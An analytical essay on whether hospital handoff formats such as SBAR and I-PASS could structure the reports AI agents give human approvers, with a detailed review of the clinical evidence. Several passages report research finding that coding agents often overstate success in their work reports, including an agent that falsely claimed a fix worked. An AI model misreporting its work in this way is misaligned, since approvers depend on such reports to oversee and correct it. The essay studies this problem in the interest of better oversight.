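# Clinical handoff protocols as models for the reports AI agents give to human approvers

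## Handoffs between clinicians and reports from AI agents

In a clinical handoff, one clinician takes over a patient's care from another. Information is easily lost at that point, so many hospitals have their staff follow a fixed format. Two of the most widely used are SBAR (situation, background, assessment, recommendation) and I-PASS (illness severity, patient summary, action list, situation awareness and contingency plans, synthesis by receiver). People who supervise AI agents face a similar problem. An agent works on a task for minutes or hours, then leaves a written report for a person who must decide whether to accept the work. Hospitals have spent some twenty years working out what a handoff should contain, and their formats, or a few fields from them, might improve agents' reports.

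The US Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality (AHRQ) publishes teamwork training for hospitals. In *Tool: Handoff*, it defines a handoff as "a standardized method for transferring information, along with authority and responsibility," when a patient's care passes from one person to another. The definition includes authority and responsibility because, according to AHRQ, confusion about who is in charge, or exactly when that changes, has been a major contributor to medical error (a preventable failure in care, whether or not it harms the patient). The sender therefore stays accountable until the receiver acknowledges the handoff, and may not assume that the receiver has read or understood a message. AHRQ considers this acknowledgment especially important when the handoff is electronic. The sender should cover how certain the diagnosis is, how the patient has responded to treatment, what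 has changed recently, and the plan, including what to do if things don't go as expected.

The Joint Commission, which accredits US hospitals, has said that communication failures were at least partly responsible for 30 percent of malpractice claims and more than 1,700 deaths over five years. AHRQ's *Making Healthcare Safer IV*, a review of patient-safety practices, repeats these figures, which cover all communication failures, not just those during handoffs. The harm caused by handoffs is hard to estimate because a bad handoff is usually one of several failures in a chain.

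AHRQ's reviewers distinguish handoffs within a unit from handoffs between units. A handoff within a unit happens when a shift ends and a colleague on the same ward takes over the patient. A handoff between units happens when the patient starts to need a different type of care. For example, someone who gets worse on a general ward may move to intensive care, where an entirely new team takes over with different methods. The AHRQ review covered only handoffs within a unit, and almost all the studies in it looked at physicians handing off to other physicians, mostly in teaching hospitals. *Emergency Department to Inpatient Care Transition*, a narrative review, notes that direct evidence is scarcer for transfers from the emergency department to a ward.

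Medicine took the idea of a structured handoff partly from other high-risk work. *Resident-led Implementation of a Standardized Handoff System*, a study of neurosurgical patients moving to intensive care, traces the Joint Commission's 2009 guidelines in part to nuclear power plants and NASA mission control. But in *Handoff strategies in settings with high consequences for failure*, Patterson, Roth and colleagues (2004) reviewed observations from shuttle mission control, nuclear plants, railroad dispatch and ambulance dispatch, and found no setting where staff covered the topics in the same order every time or where the incoming person read the information back.

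### SBAR and I-PASS

SBAR gives a shape to a message about a problem, often an urgent one. The typical case is a nurse who phones a physician because a patient is getting worse. AHRQ's *Tool: SBAR* sets out the four parts as follows:

- Situation: who is speaking, which patient this concerns, and what is happening now.
- Background: the history that bears on the problem, the signs and symptoms, and any test results.
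- Assessment: what the speaker thinks the problem is, and what else it could be.
- Recommendation (or request): what the speaker wants, and by when. The speaker then repeats the other person's answer to make sure of it.

The nurse in this example remains responsible for the patient and wants a decision from someone with the authority to make it. Clinicians also use SBAR for shift changes, and several variants add letters (ISBAR, SBARR). AHRQ describes SBAR as a menu from which teams pick the parts they need, in any order, so two hospitals that both report using it may be doing rather different things.

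I-PASS is a format for handing over a patient. Starmer, Spector and colleagues (2012) set it out in *I-pass, a mnemonic to standardize verbal handoffs*, published in *Pediatrics*, and AHRQ's *Tool: I-PASS* lists what goes under each letter. Illness severity is a single word: stable, watcher or unstable. Williams, Chien and Ribeira, who teach the format to emergency physicians at Stanford, define a watcher as a patient who "any clinician feels may be at risk of deterioration." The patient summary covers the events that led to admission, the course of treatment and the current assessment. The action list gives the remaining tasks, each with a time and an owner. Under situation awareness and contingency plans, the sender explains what is going on and how to respond to what might happen. The last step, synthesis, is done by the receiver, who summarizes what he or she has heard, asks questions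 and restates the main tasks.

Here is how a day resident (a physician in training) might hand an invented patient to the night resident:

- Illness severity: watcher.
- Patient summary: woman of 64, second day in hospital with pneumonia, on antibiotics since yesterday morning. Her oxygen need rose this afternoon from 2 to 4 liters a minute. Pneumonia probably explains the rise, but a clot in the lung remains possible.
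- Action list: night resident to look up the chest CT by 20:00 (scan at 18:30, result not back yet).
- Night resident to repeat the blood gas test at 22:00.
- Situation awareness: she tires quickly and plays down her symptoms.
- Contingency plans: if the CT shows a clot, call the senior physician about starting an anticoagulant. If her oxygen saturation stays under 90% on 6 liters, call intensive care.
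- Synthesis by receiver: the night resident repeats the plan but puts the blood gas test at midnight, and the day resident corrects the time.

The CT result is a pending item, meaning unfinished work that someone has requested or begun, or a result that has not yet come back. The possible clot is an uncertainty. AHRQ counts uncertainty among the things a sender must pass on, but I-PASS has no letter for it. Here it appeared in the last sentence of the summary, which a hurried day resident could easily have left out.

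I-PASS has separate fields for pending items and contingency plans, and the researchers who tested it treated both as required. In *Changes in medical errors after implementation of a handoff program* (2014), a study of nine hospitals where medical errors fell by 23% after I-PASS and its training program were introduced, a to-do list counted as present only if it listed tasks or stated that there was nothing to do. The same rule applied to contingency plans. A blank field is ambiguous because the sender may have had nothing to add or may have forgotten to fill it in. A written "nothing to do" gives the receiver some reason to think that the sender considered the matter. That reason is weaker if staff fill in the field by habit. *Emergency Department to Inpatient Care Transition* raises this concern about SBAR, whose effect depends partly on whether people use it to convey uncertainty that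 a colleague can act on or merely to complete a form.

### Agents, logs, reports and approvers

An agent is an AI system that carries out a task over many steps by using tools such as a file editor, a terminal or a browser. Suppose a developer asks an agent to fix a bug in a program. The agent opens and searches files, changes some lines, runs the tests, reads the failures and changes more lines, perhaps taking a hundred steps in all. The log is the full record of those tool calls and their results. When the agent finishes or stops, it writes an agent report, which may be a few paragraphs long, on what it did and the state of the work. The approver is the person who decides whether to accept the work or allow the agent's next action, in this case the developer.

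Few approvers read the whole log, even when they have access to it. *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (Yang, He and colleagues, 2026) describes how developers now hand a task to an agent, turn to something else, and come back to a report, which they use to decide what to review, accept or look into further. Some practice vibe coding, in which a person describes a goal in ordinary language and barely reviews the resulting code. Developers use agents to save time, and following each action would use up the time saved. So the report often becomes the main account of what the agent changed and established. Other agents depend on such accounts too, because an agent that resumes the work in a new session has only the records of the earlier one.

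In one case from the study, a user reported that a program failed because tables were missing from its database. The agent added code to create the tables and reported that this ensured they would exist when the program needed them. The user restarted the server, got the same errors and objected. The agent looked again and found that its code threw away every database instruction because each block of instructions began with a comment. The agent had changed the code, but its claim about the result was false. Yang and colleagues found at least one false or unsupported claim in 37% of the 435 reports they sampled.

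The quality of an agent's report is separate from the quality of its work. An agent can accurately describe a task it left unfinished, or finish a task and misdescribe how it did so. A handoff format can directly change only the report, although a better report may help the approver catch bad work sooner.

All of this evidence comes from software development, where the user could restart the server to check the result. An approver whose agent has spent the afternoon writing to suppliers has no such quick check, and probably relies on the report even more.

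### Where the two cases match

The parts of a clinical handoff have fairly clear counterparts in an agent's work.

| Part | Between clinicians | Between agent and approver |
|---|---|---|
| Sender | The clinician who goes off shift, or who calls for a decision | The agent |
| Receiver | The clinician who takes the patient, or answers the call | The approver |
| Work in progress | The patient's care | The task, such as a change to a program |
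| Record | The patient's chart | The log |
| What the receiver must decide | What to do next for the patient, and when to change the plan | Whether to accept the work, send it back, or allow the next action |

The last row shows the most obvious mismatch, because a clinician at a shift change takes over the work, whereas an approver judges it. An agent that asks permission for its next action is more like a nurse phoning a physician than a resident handing off patients at the end of a shift.

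Clinical handoffs and agent reports also differ in how much of their content is already on record. Bishop, Stull and colleagues (2026), in *Structured State Reconciliation for Human-AI Task Handover*, compare the two sources available when a person hands over a task. System records are precise and timestamped, but they omit whatever no instrument captured. The worker's own account includes intentions and observations that appear in no record, but it also has gaps and memory errors. A day resident who mentions that a patient plays down her symptoms may well be adding something that the chart lacks. An agent acts through its tools, and the log holds every call, so its report is largely a selection from an existing record (the agent's reasons for a choice may be an exception). The approver's difficulty is mainly the effort of finding the facts in that record. Clinicians face this difficulty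 too. Bishop and colleagues cite research in which junior doctors preparing a handoff were more likely to rely on memory alone for facts that took longer to verify, and made more errors as a result.

In the control rooms that Patterson and colleagues studied, every handoff was a face-to-face conversation. Incoming staff also looked over displays of the system's current state, and most scanned the recent log entries before the conversation began. In 16 shift changes at NASA, eight of the 75 questions asked served to detect errors, such as "Do you know that for sure?" Hospital staff lack displays that show a patient's status and history at a glance, so they have to put more into words. An approver who reads only the report has neither the display nor the conversation. But a developer can keep questioning a coding agent after it reports, as the user with the missing tables did, whereas the outgoing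 person in the control rooms was, with few exceptions, unavailable after the update.

It is less clear which kind of clinical handoff an agent report resembles. When one agent resumes another's unfinished task, the report is comparable to a shift-change handoff. A report to an approver looks more like a transfer between units, because an event in the work triggers it (the agent finishes or gets stuck) and the receiver has a different job from the sender. If so, the AHRQ review covers the less similar kind, since it was limited to handoffs within a unit.

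Handoff formats are meant to prevent omissions. Tired and interrupted clinicians leave things out, and a standard list of topics means that they rely less on whatever comes to mind. Agents may leave things out too, but when Yang and colleagues sorted the false and unsupported claims, the most common problem was overstated success, where an agent said that it had completed a task or that a feature worked when its records did not establish this. A reminder to mention unfinished work is an obvious remedy for forgetting. It is much less clear that it would reduce overstatement, because an agent that wrongly reports a task as complete can also wrongly write "none" under pending items.

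The case for borrowing handoff formats from hospitals depends on whether they worked there and whether what made them work would also be present between an agent and an approver. If I-PASS prevented errors because a required field reminded the day resident about the CT scan, an agent might benefit from the same field. But if it prevented them because two people talked about the patient, or because senior physicians watched residents and corrected them, a form that an agent fills in and an approver reads alone would lose most of the benefit.

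No published trial appears to have used SBAR or I-PASS for agent reports and measured what approvers then did. Bishop and colleagues come fairly close. They had software combine system records with workers' own reports for 13 half-finished tasks, and scored the results by how much searching each would save a successor and how much misinformation it would pass on. But the workers were people, the successor was hypothetical, and nobody had to approve anything. For now, an answer to the second question has to combine hospital studies with separate studies of agents, and applying the hospital findings to agents is an inference.

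## Whether I-PASS reduced medical errors

The main evidence for I-PASS comes from three studies led by Amy Starmer, a pediatrician at Boston Children's Hospital. All three compared outcomes before and after hospitals introduced the handoff program, without a randomized control group. Errors or harm to patients fell by between 23% and 55%, depending on the study and the measure. Two other research groups have run randomized trials, and neither found a significant effect on patients. I think these two results should be interpreted differently, because one of the trials mostly did not measure the right thing.

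The I-PASS program probably prevented errors in some hospitals, but it is uncertain how many errors it prevented, and none of the studies shows what any single field in the handoff contributed.

### One hospital, then nine

In 2013, Starmer, Sectish and colleagues reported on a handoff program introduced on two general children's wards in one teaching hospital. According to AHRQ's summary, medical errors fell from 33.8 to 18.3 per 100 admissions after the program began, a drop of 46%. Preventable adverse events (harm to a patient caused by a medical error) fell from 3.3 to 1.5 per 100, but this result is based on only about 30 events in 1,255 admissions.

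The format in that study, SIGNOUT?, was older than I-PASS. Like I-PASS, it had places for unfinished tasks and for what might happen overnight, and it ended by inviting questions. The hospital also moved handoffs to a quiet, private space and merged separate handoffs into one for the whole team, so even at this stage it was impossible to tell how much of the improvement came from the format.

For the nine-hospital study, Starmer (2014) and her colleagues replaced SIGNOUT? with I-PASS and built a larger program around it. The I-PASS bundle had seven parts:

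- the I-PASS mnemonic;
- a two-hour workshop on teamwork and handoff techniques;
- a one-hour session of role-play and simulation;
- a computer module for independent study;
- a development program for faculty (the senior physicians who teach residents);
- observation tools, which faculty used to give residents feedback on their handoffs;
- a campaign to change habits and culture, with a logo and posters.

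Every patient was supposed to get both a written and an oral handoff. Seven hospitals built the written format into their electronic records, and the other two used word-processing programs. Each hospital collected data for six months, spent six months introducing the bundle, and then collected data for another six months at the same time of year as the first period. The hospitals started in three waves between January 2011 and May 2013. The study covered 10,740 admissions to children's wards, none of them in intensive care.

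To find errors, a research nurse at each hospital checked all records and orders on the ward five days a week. The nurse reviewed formal incident reports, asked the ward's nurses for reports, and collected surveys that residents completed after each shift. Two physicians then classified each suspected incident as an adverse event, as a near miss or an error with little potential for harm, or as neither. They also judged whether each adverse event was preventable. They did not know whether an incident came from before or after the program.

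The two physicians agreed on 70% of incidents. Some of that agreement would have happened by chance, so the researchers also reported kappa, a statistic that corrects for it:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

A kappa of 0 means agreement no better than chance, and 1 means perfect agreement. Here it was 0.47, which implies that the physicians would have agreed on about 43% of incidents by chance. On preventability, they agreed 72% of the time, with a kappa of 0.44. Both kappas are modest, though the researchers say they are similar to those in earlier patient-safety studies. The physicians settled their disagreements by discussion. They didn't know whether an incident came from before or after I-PASS was introduced, so their mistakes would tend to shrink a real difference rather than create a false one.

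Medical errors fell 23%, from 24.5 to 18.8 per 100 admissions. Preventable adverse events fell 30%, from 4.7 to 3.3 per 100 admissions. Both changes were statistically significant.

Oral handoffs took 2.4 minutes per patient before the I-PASS program and 2.5 minutes after it, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Research assistants also followed residents for 8,128 hours and found no significant change in the time they spent with patients or at a computer. These measurements don't include the hours that residents and faculty spent on training.

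### Which errors fell, and where

Medication errors made up about half of all errors before the program. They fell only from 12.0 to 11.1 per 100 admissions, a difference that could easily be due to chance. All other errors combined fell by about 39%. Diagnostic errors fell from 3.3 to 2.1 per 100 admissions, but errors related to procedures, falls and hospital infections did not change significantly.

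One plausible explanation is that handoffs carry information that matters for diagnosis. A night resident who knows that a clot is possible is more likely to look for one. But when a physician types the wrong dose into an order, the mistake may be unrelated to the last handoff. An agent's report might likewise help an approver notice that the agent misunderstood the task, but do little about a mistake in one of the agent's hundred steps.

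The breakdown by error type has some oddities, however. About 40% of the total fall was in "other and multifactorial" errors. Errors related to taking a history or examining the patient fell from 43 to zero, which is surprising across more than 5,000 admissions. A change in how people sorted the errors might explain part of this. If so, the total would be unaffected, but the figures for individual types would be less reliable.

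The results also varied a lot between hospitals. The rates and P values below come from Starmer's article, and the percentage changes are calculated from its counts.

| Site | Errors per 100 admissions, before | After | Change in rate | P value |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 1 | 54.0 | 29.8 | −45% | <0.001 |
| 2 | 25.9 | 15.7 | −39% | 0.01 |
| 3 | 56.3 | 39.8 | −29% | <0.001 |
| 4 | 16.2 | 9.5 | −42% | 0.003 |
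| 5 | 22.1 | 26.0 | +18% | 0.08 |
| 6 | 14.4 | 10.3 | −28% | 0.01 |
| 7 | 19.0 | 20.2 | +6% | 0.67 |
| 8 | 20.8 | 16.6 | −20% | 0.20 |
| 9 | 10.8 | 7.9 | −27% | 0.05 |
| All | 24.5 | 18.8 | −23% | <0.001 |

Before the program, Site 1 had 9% of the admissions but a fifth of the errors, and its error rate then fell by almost half. The other eight sites had 1,073 errors in 5,005 admissions before the program and 860 in 4,818 after, so their combined rate fell by about 17%, from 21.4 to 17.9 per 100 admissions.

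The error rate fell at seven of the nine sites, and the median change was a fall of 28%, larger than the overall fall. The overall fall is smaller because the rate rose at site 5, the largest site. If each site counts as one observation, the average fall is 25%, with a 95% confidence interval from 9% to 39% (calculated from the article's table, not reported in the article). So the fall doesn't depend on site 1, but its size is quite uncertain.

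At three sites, the error rate did not fall by a statistically significant amount. The rate at site 8 fell by 20%, and the study may have had too few patients there to detect a change of that size. The rates at sites 5 and 7 rose, though not significantly, which is harder to explain. AHRQ mentions only one site with more errors afterwards, which is correct for the raw counts. Site 7 had fewer errors, but its rate rose because admissions fell by a larger proportion.

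Handoffs improved significantly at all nine sites, including the three where errors did not clearly fall. Starmer's team suggests that sites may have differed in how they found errors or in how consistently they carried out the program, and either could be true. But the three sites also show that a hospital can improve its written and spoken handoffs without a clear fall in errors.

### Whether the program caused the fall

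Starmer's team acknowledges that a before-and-after study cannot prove causation, but considers the program the most likely explanation, partly because handoffs and error rates improved together. The three sites where only the handoffs clearly improved weaken this argument. A more informative test would be whether the sites whose handoffs improved most also had the largest falls in errors.

The better argument concerns nonpreventable adverse events, such as a side effect of a correctly prescribed drug. A better handoff shouldn't affect these, but if the research nurses had searched less carefully in the second period, they would have found fewer of them too. The rate of nonpreventable events hardly changed, from 3.0 to 2.8 per 100 admissions, while preventable adverse events fell by 30%.

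This check cannot rule out a real fall of around a fifth, because the rates imply only about 310 nonpreventable events in the whole study. It is also weak evidence about errors that harmed nobody, which made up about 80% of all errors. A nurse who has become slightly less thorough would probably still notice a child who was harmed, but might miss a wrong order that someone corrected in time.

The nurses inevitably knew whether the program had started, which is the study's most serious weakness after the lack of a control group. The physicians who classified incidents did not know which period each incident came from, but they could only classify what the nurses gave them. The researchers tried to reduce the risk of bias by using nurses who were not investigators and training them in a standard procedure.

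A smaller concern is that the residents' surveys may have had less chance of picking up errors after the program. Residents completed 1,729 surveys before it and 1,489 after it, about 9% fewer per admission, although the response rate was about 93% in both periods. The surveys were only one of several sources, and the drop in their number could not account for the whole fall in errors.

Without a control group, it is also hard to rule out other changes in the hospitals as the cause. Comparing the same months of the year removes seasonal effects, and the staggered start makes it less likely that a single outside event affected every hospital. Neither rules out a general improvement in hospital safety over those years. Still, the effects of careless searching and a general trend would both have to be fairly large to produce a fall of this size, and it seems more likely than not that the program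 prevented some errors.

### The 32-hospital study

*Implementation of the I-PASS handoff program in diverse clinical environments* (Starmer, Spector and colleagues, 2023) tested whether the program would work outside children's wards and without the resources of a clinical study. It followed 12 community hospitals and 20 academic hospitals between 2015 and 2017. Most of the participating units were in internal medicine or pediatrics. Two outside physicians mentored each hospital through monthly calls with local leaders and a one-day visit.

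Major harm from handoffs fell by 47%, from 1.7 to 0.9 events per resident per year of service. Minor harm fell by the same proportion, from 17.5 to 9.3. The share of written handoffs that usually or always had all five parts of I-PASS rose from 10% to 74%.

These figures rest on a much weaker measure than the one in the nine-hospital study. Residents reported in a survey how many patients had been harmed because of a problematic handoff during their latest period of service, typically two to four weeks, and nobody searched patients' records. The residents knew whether the program had started, and they had to judge for themselves whether a handoff was to blame. Those who had just been through the training, with its posters and feedback from senior physicians, might well have expected fewer such cases and so reported fewer. The training could also have made residents quicker to notice a bad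 handoff, which would have increased the number they reported.

The baseline data are also limited, since only 245 of the 1,942 surveys came from before the program. If each survey covered two to four weeks, the baseline rate for major harm is based on roughly 16 to 32 reported events. The overall response rate was 58.6%. In the community hospitals alone, the fall in reported harm was not quite statistically significant (P = 0.069).

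Starmer and colleagues find it reassuring that the 47% fall was similar in size to those in their earlier studies, which used more intensive methods. This is some support, but 47% is about twice the fall in medical errors across the nine hospitals. The researchers also chose the 32 hospitals from 80 applications, so these hospitals were probably more committed than most.

Six of the authors hold equity in the I-PASS Patient Safety Institute, a company that trains hospitals in handoffs. They state that they designed the study before anyone conceived of the company, and that statisticians with no involvement in the company did all the analyses. These safeguards reduce the risk of bias in the analysis more than in the data, which came from residents and faculty who knew what the program was meant to achieve.

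### The two randomized trials

Both trials took place in intensive care and used a stepped-wedge design, in which all units start with their usual practice and switch to the new one in random order. Researchers can then compare units that have switched with those that haven't yet, which helps separate the program's effect from a general trend.

*Effect of Standardized Handoff Curriculum on Improved Clinician Preparedness* (Parent, LaGrone and colleagues, 2018) tested UW-IPASS, a version of I-PASS developed at the University of Washington. The trial included eight intensive care units and 1,488 handoffs, according to *Standardized handoff improves ICU provider preparedness, reduces early morning order entry* in Becker's Hospital Review. Clinicians felt better prepared for their shifts. Periop Leader, a publication for surgical managers, reports a 3% decrease in communication errors and no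 change in the length of handoffs.

This trial gives no evidence that patients were better off, though accounts differ on whether it measured outcomes such as length of stay. PSNet's *Effect of Standardized Handoff Curriculum on Improved Clinician Preparedness* reports no association between the curriculum and length of stay, time on a ventilator or reintubation (putting a breathing tube back in). UW Medicine's press release, *Protocol improves ICU patient hand offs shift changes*, says the study did not measure outcomes such as length of stay or mortality. PSNet's account is probably the right one, because AHRQ's reviewers counted the trial among those with clinical outcomes.

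The other trial is more informative. Jorro-Barón, Suarez-Anzorena and colleagues (2020), in *Implementing a program to improve handoffs and reduce adverse events*, tested a Spanish version of the I-PASS bundle in six pediatric intensive care units in Argentina. A Chinese health-care site gives the results in *BMJ子刊:在阿根廷的儿科重症监护病房中改善交接和减少不良事件的计划的实施* (2021). The researchers reviewed 1,465 patient records and observed 841 handoffs. After units switched to I-PASS, clinicians followed the format significantly better in both oral and written handoffs, and handoffs took no longer. But the rate of preventable adverse events stayed at 60.4 per 1,000 patient-days, and staff didn't think communication had improved.

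AHRQ's reviewers respond to these disappointing results by arguing that studies outside the development team used outcomes that were probably much less sensitive than a count of medical errors. This is a reasonable point about length of stay, which depends mostly on how ill the patient is. It also applies to *Sustained Improvement in Quality of Patient Handoffs After Orthopaedic Surgery I-PASS Intervention* (Stenquist, Yeung and colleagues, 2022), which found better handoffs for 18 months but no significant change in readmissions or complications. Few readmissions after an orthopedic operation are likely to result from a poor handoff.

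The reply fits the Argentine trial poorly. Preventable adverse events were one of the two main outcomes in the nine-hospital study, where they fell by 30%. The Argentine trial left out errors that caused no harm, so it could have missed an effect on those. Handoffs may also cause a smaller share of the harm in intensive care than on the wards. The rate of preventable harm in the Argentine units was about six times the rate on the wards in the nine-hospital study, when the ward rate is converted using the average stay of 4.9 days. This comparison is rough because the studies looked for harm in different ways, but much of the additional harm may come from the treatments and the severity of illness.

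Although the two rates in the Argentine trial were identical, the 95% confidence interval runs from a 26% fall in preventable adverse events to a 34% rise. A simple interval calculated from the counts in the nine-hospital study runs from a fall of 15% to one of 42%. A true reduction of about 20% would therefore fit both studies. The Argentine result makes a large effect in intensive care unlikely, but it doesn't show that the bundle has no effect.

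### Why AHRQ rates the evidence as moderate

AHRQ's reviewers concluded in January 2025 that I-PASS "probably improves patient clinical outcomes" and rated the certainty of the evidence as moderate. They reviewed ten studies of I-PASS, its variants and its precursor. Most were before-and-after studies, so their designs would have earned a rating of low. The reviewers also recorded serious limitations in the consistency of the results.

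The reviewers raised the rating by one step because of other kinds of evidence. There is a convincing theory of why a structured handoff should help, and similar practices appear to have worked in other fields, such as air travel. They also gave weight to how well the studies described their settings and the way hospitals introduced the program. In their discussion, they add that I-PASS has repeatedly improved the information clinicians pass on.

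These are sensible reasons to think that I-PASS works, but they are not additional measurements of harm to patients. The last is an especially uncertain guide to outcomes, because the Argentine units also passed on better information. The comparison with other industries is also mixed, because staff in the control rooms that Patterson and colleagues reviewed handed over dangerous systems without a fixed order of topics.

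The main weakness, which the reviewers acknowledge, is that the favorable evidence on clinical outcomes comes "almost entirely from the developers," while studies elsewhere with stronger designs more often found no benefit. One exception in the review is a 2019 before-and-after study by Dewar and colleagues, none of whom co-wrote the nine-hospital study. They reported fewer medical errors and preventable adverse events on a family medicine ward.

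The pattern could mean that the developers' studies were biased in favor of the program, or that the developers were better at introducing it. They had written the training materials and supplied experienced mentors to the 32 hospitals. AHRQ's reviewers note that other teams may have left out parts of the program, such as the teamwork training. If the difference comes from how the program was carried out, a hospital that adopts only the format should expect a smaller benefit than the developers achieved.

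### The effect of a single field

Starmer's team combined many changes because earlier safety programs had succeeded that way. They acknowledge that they therefore can't say which parts mattered most. The 32-hospital study and the Argentine trial have the same limitation. No study here compared I-PASS with a version that lacked, say, contingency plans, or compared wards given only the format with wards given the format and training. A German trial of a tablet checklist based on SBAR came closest to testing a format alone, and it found no significant difference in its three main clinical outcomes.

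Only part of the I-PASS bundle has an obvious counterpart for agents. A developer can put the five I-PASS headings into an agent's instructions in a few minutes. The workshop, role-play and campaign were meant to change the habits of busy people, and an agent may follow a format without them. If they did nothing else, leaving them out would make little difference to an agent's reports.

But besides getting residents to fill in the fields, the training may have improved their judgment about what to write, because senior physicians gave them feedback. The residents who received handoffs also had the same training as those who gave them, so they knew what to expect and what to ask, whereas an approver has had no such preparation.

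In the Argentine units and at three of the nine North American sites, clinicians followed the I-PASS format more closely without a clear fall in errors or harm. A fuller report is therefore not enough evidence of a better outcome, and a test of agent reports would have to measure whether approvers make better decisions. The North American study also can't show that a required field for pending items or contingency plans caused the 23% fall in medical errors, because every hospital introduced those fields together with the rest of the bundle.

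## SBAR and requests for a decision

The evidence for SBAR is weaker than for I-PASS, but SBAR is a better match for an agent's request for permission in the middle of a task. Its inventors wanted to help junior people get decisions from senior ones.

Doug Bonacum served as an ensign, the most junior rank of officer, on a US Navy nuclear submarine. After his night shift, he had to brief the captain about dangers that might develop. He covered the situation, the background, his assessment and his recommendation, the four parts that give SBAR its name. He later joined Kaiser Permanente, a large American health-care organization, where he, Michael Leonard and Suzanne Graham adapted the technique, according to the Institute for Healthcare Improvement (2017). Bonacum developed it there for conversations between nurses and obstetricians. The institute's *SBAR Tool* includes a worksheet on which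 a clinician can organize information before speaking to a physician about a critically ill patient.

### The recommendation

*Impact of the communication and patient hand-off tool SBAR on patient safety* (Müller, Jürgens and colleagues, 2018) gives an example of an SBAR call. The caller tells Dr. Preston that Mr. Lakewood, a 54-year-old with chronic lung disease, is having trouble breathing and has suddenly become much worse. The caller hears no breath sounds in the right side of his chest and suspects a collapsed lung. At the end of the call, the caller asks the doctor to come right now and says they think the patient needs a chest tube.

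A more timid caller might have stopped after the breath sounds and hoped the doctor would draw the right conclusion. NHS England's *SBAR Implementation and Training Guide* (2017) calls this "hinting and hoping" and attributes it to inexperience and the caller's position in the hierarchy. When the format has a place for a recommendation, a nurse who proposes a chest tube is following procedure, not overstepping. Physicians also learn to expect a recommendation, and at OSF, a hospital group that adopted SBAR early, they learned to ask for it if the caller left it out, according to Relias Media's *SBAR checklist can cut risk at patient handoff*. SBAR's inventors, Leonard, Graham and Bonacum, argued in *The human factor* (2004) that hospitals need both standard communication tools and an environment in which people can speak up.

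Agents probably don't need this encouragement, since the most common problem Yang and colleagues found in coding agents' reports was overstated success. The recommendation may still help an approver, because a specific proposal is easier to accept, refuse or amend than a description of a problem.

A little clinical evidence supports this second benefit. AHRQ PSNet's *Implementing SBAR across a large multihospital health system* (2017) summarizes a study in which Compton and colleagues found that physicians were more likely to be able to make a clinical decision when the caller had used SBAR correctly. It is unclear whether SBAR caused the difference, because a straightforward problem is easier both to present in four parts and to decide.

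### Permission requests and work reports

Like the nurse who phones Dr. Preston, an agent that stops mid-task to ask for permission still has the task but needs an answer about a particular action before it can continue. Because the agent knows which decision it needs, its request can leave out everything that doesn't bear on that decision. A report that hands over ongoing work can't be so selective, since nobody knows which facts the next person will need. I-PASS therefore has sections for unfinished tasks and for things that might go wrong later, instead of SBAR's section for a recommendation.

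A request also reaches the approver while they can still prevent the action, whereas a work report usually arrives after the agent has acted. So a request should make clear what the action would change and whether anyone could undo it.

Here is how an agent might ask an approver for a decision in SBAR form. The case is invented.

- Situation: the disk on the server that takes customer orders is 96% full and will probably fill up at about 17:00. The agent wants to clear space but has not deleted anything yet.
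- Background: one folder holds 212 GB of database backups, the newest from March 3. Since March 4, the nightly backups have gone to another server. No script on this server reads the folder.
- Assessment: the old backups are probably unnecessary. But the agent has not checked whether the other server has copies, so these may be the only backups from before March.
- Recommendation: move the folder to archive storage instead of deleting it. This takes about 40 minutes, costs about $5 a month and is easy to reverse. Please answer by 16:00. If there is no answer, the agent will leave the files alone, and the server may stop taking orders.

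If the agent had instead displayed a command to delete the folder and asked for a yes or no, a busy approver might well have said yes without learning that the backups could be the only copies. SBAR's four headings don't guarantee that the agent will report this fact, but AHRQ's version of the assessment gives it an obvious place by including what else the problem could be.

The last sentence of the example goes beyond SBAR. A nurse can phone someone else if the physician doesn't answer, but an agent may wait or go ahead, so the approver needs to know which it will do.

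Simple requests don't need all four parts of SBAR. OSF's leaders told staff to skip it for simple calls, such as when a nurse phones a physician with a lab result the physician asked for an hour earlier. Similarly, an agent that wants to run the same tests for the fifth time can just ask. If it wrote four paragraphs each time, the approver would probably stop reading them, even when a request was important, such as one involving backups.

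When an approver receives a final report, they must decide whether to accept the work, and they will then be responsible for anything left unfinished. The report could mostly follow I-PASS but include a recommendation, as in SBAR, for example "accept this change, but don't release it until the load test has finished."

### The effect of SBAR on patients

Hospitals adopted SBAR well before anyone had tested it properly. *Systematic review of handoff mnemonics literature* (2009) found 46 articles describing 24 handoff mnemonics. SBAR was cited most often, but only four of the studies had tested any mnemonic, and those were small.

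Müller and colleagues searched the literature in January 2017 and found 11 studies that had introduced SBAR as the main change and measured at least one patient outcome. The studies tested 14 of their 26 outcomes for statistical significance, and of these, eight improved significantly and six showed no significant change. Researchers reported the other 12 without a test, 11 as improved and one as worse. Müller and colleagues rated nine of the 11 studies as weak.

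They found the best evidence in phone calls from nurses to physicians, which is also the use of SBAR closest to an agent's request for permission. But even this evidence is thin:

- Field and colleagues ran a randomized trial in nursing homes, the only study rated strong. Nurses used SBAR to phone doctors about patients taking warfarin, a blood thinner that needs careful dosing. The patients' blood tests were in the target range 4.5% more of the time, but harm from warfarin, the trial's primary outcome, did not fall significantly.
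- De Meester and colleagues compared a hospital before and after it introduced SBAR, mainly for calls about patients who were getting worse. Unexpected deaths fell from 0.99 to 0.34 per 1,000 admissions, while admissions to intensive care rose from 13.1 to 14.8 per 1,000. Müller and colleagues count both changes as improvements.
- Two before-and-after studies looked at transfers from nursing homes to hospitals. The shorter one, by Devereaux, found fewer avoidable hospitalizations and readmissions. The longer one, by Jarboe, found no significant difference.

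The results from De Meester's hospital make sense if nurses got help sooner, so that patients went to intensive care instead of dying on the ward. But a fall of two-thirds is surprisingly large for a change in how people talk on the phone, and without a control group it could have other causes. Müller and colleagues suggest that staff in the nursing homes may have used SBAR less over time, but this is a guess because neither study recorded how much they used it.

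The German checklist trial, which came later, tested ISBAR3, an SBAR variant that adds identification at the start and readback and risk at the end. According to AHRQ, 61 physicians in seven intensive care wards used it as a tablet checklist at shift changes, after brief instructions. In the control periods, they used the same tablets with a checklist about matters such as vaccination and insurance. This helped separate the effect of ISBAR3 from the extra care people sometimes take when they have a new tool or know that someone is studying them. Across 1,038 admissions, the trial found no significant difference in mortality, length of stay or readmission to intensive care. Patients did have better organ-failure scores in their first 24 hours during the ISBAR3 periods, but one favorable result alongside three null ones is weak evidence of a benefit.

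This trial is a fairly good test of adding a checklist with little training, as a developer would do with an agent. But the physicians used SBAR to hand over patients, so the trial is a poor test of SBAR as a request for a decision.

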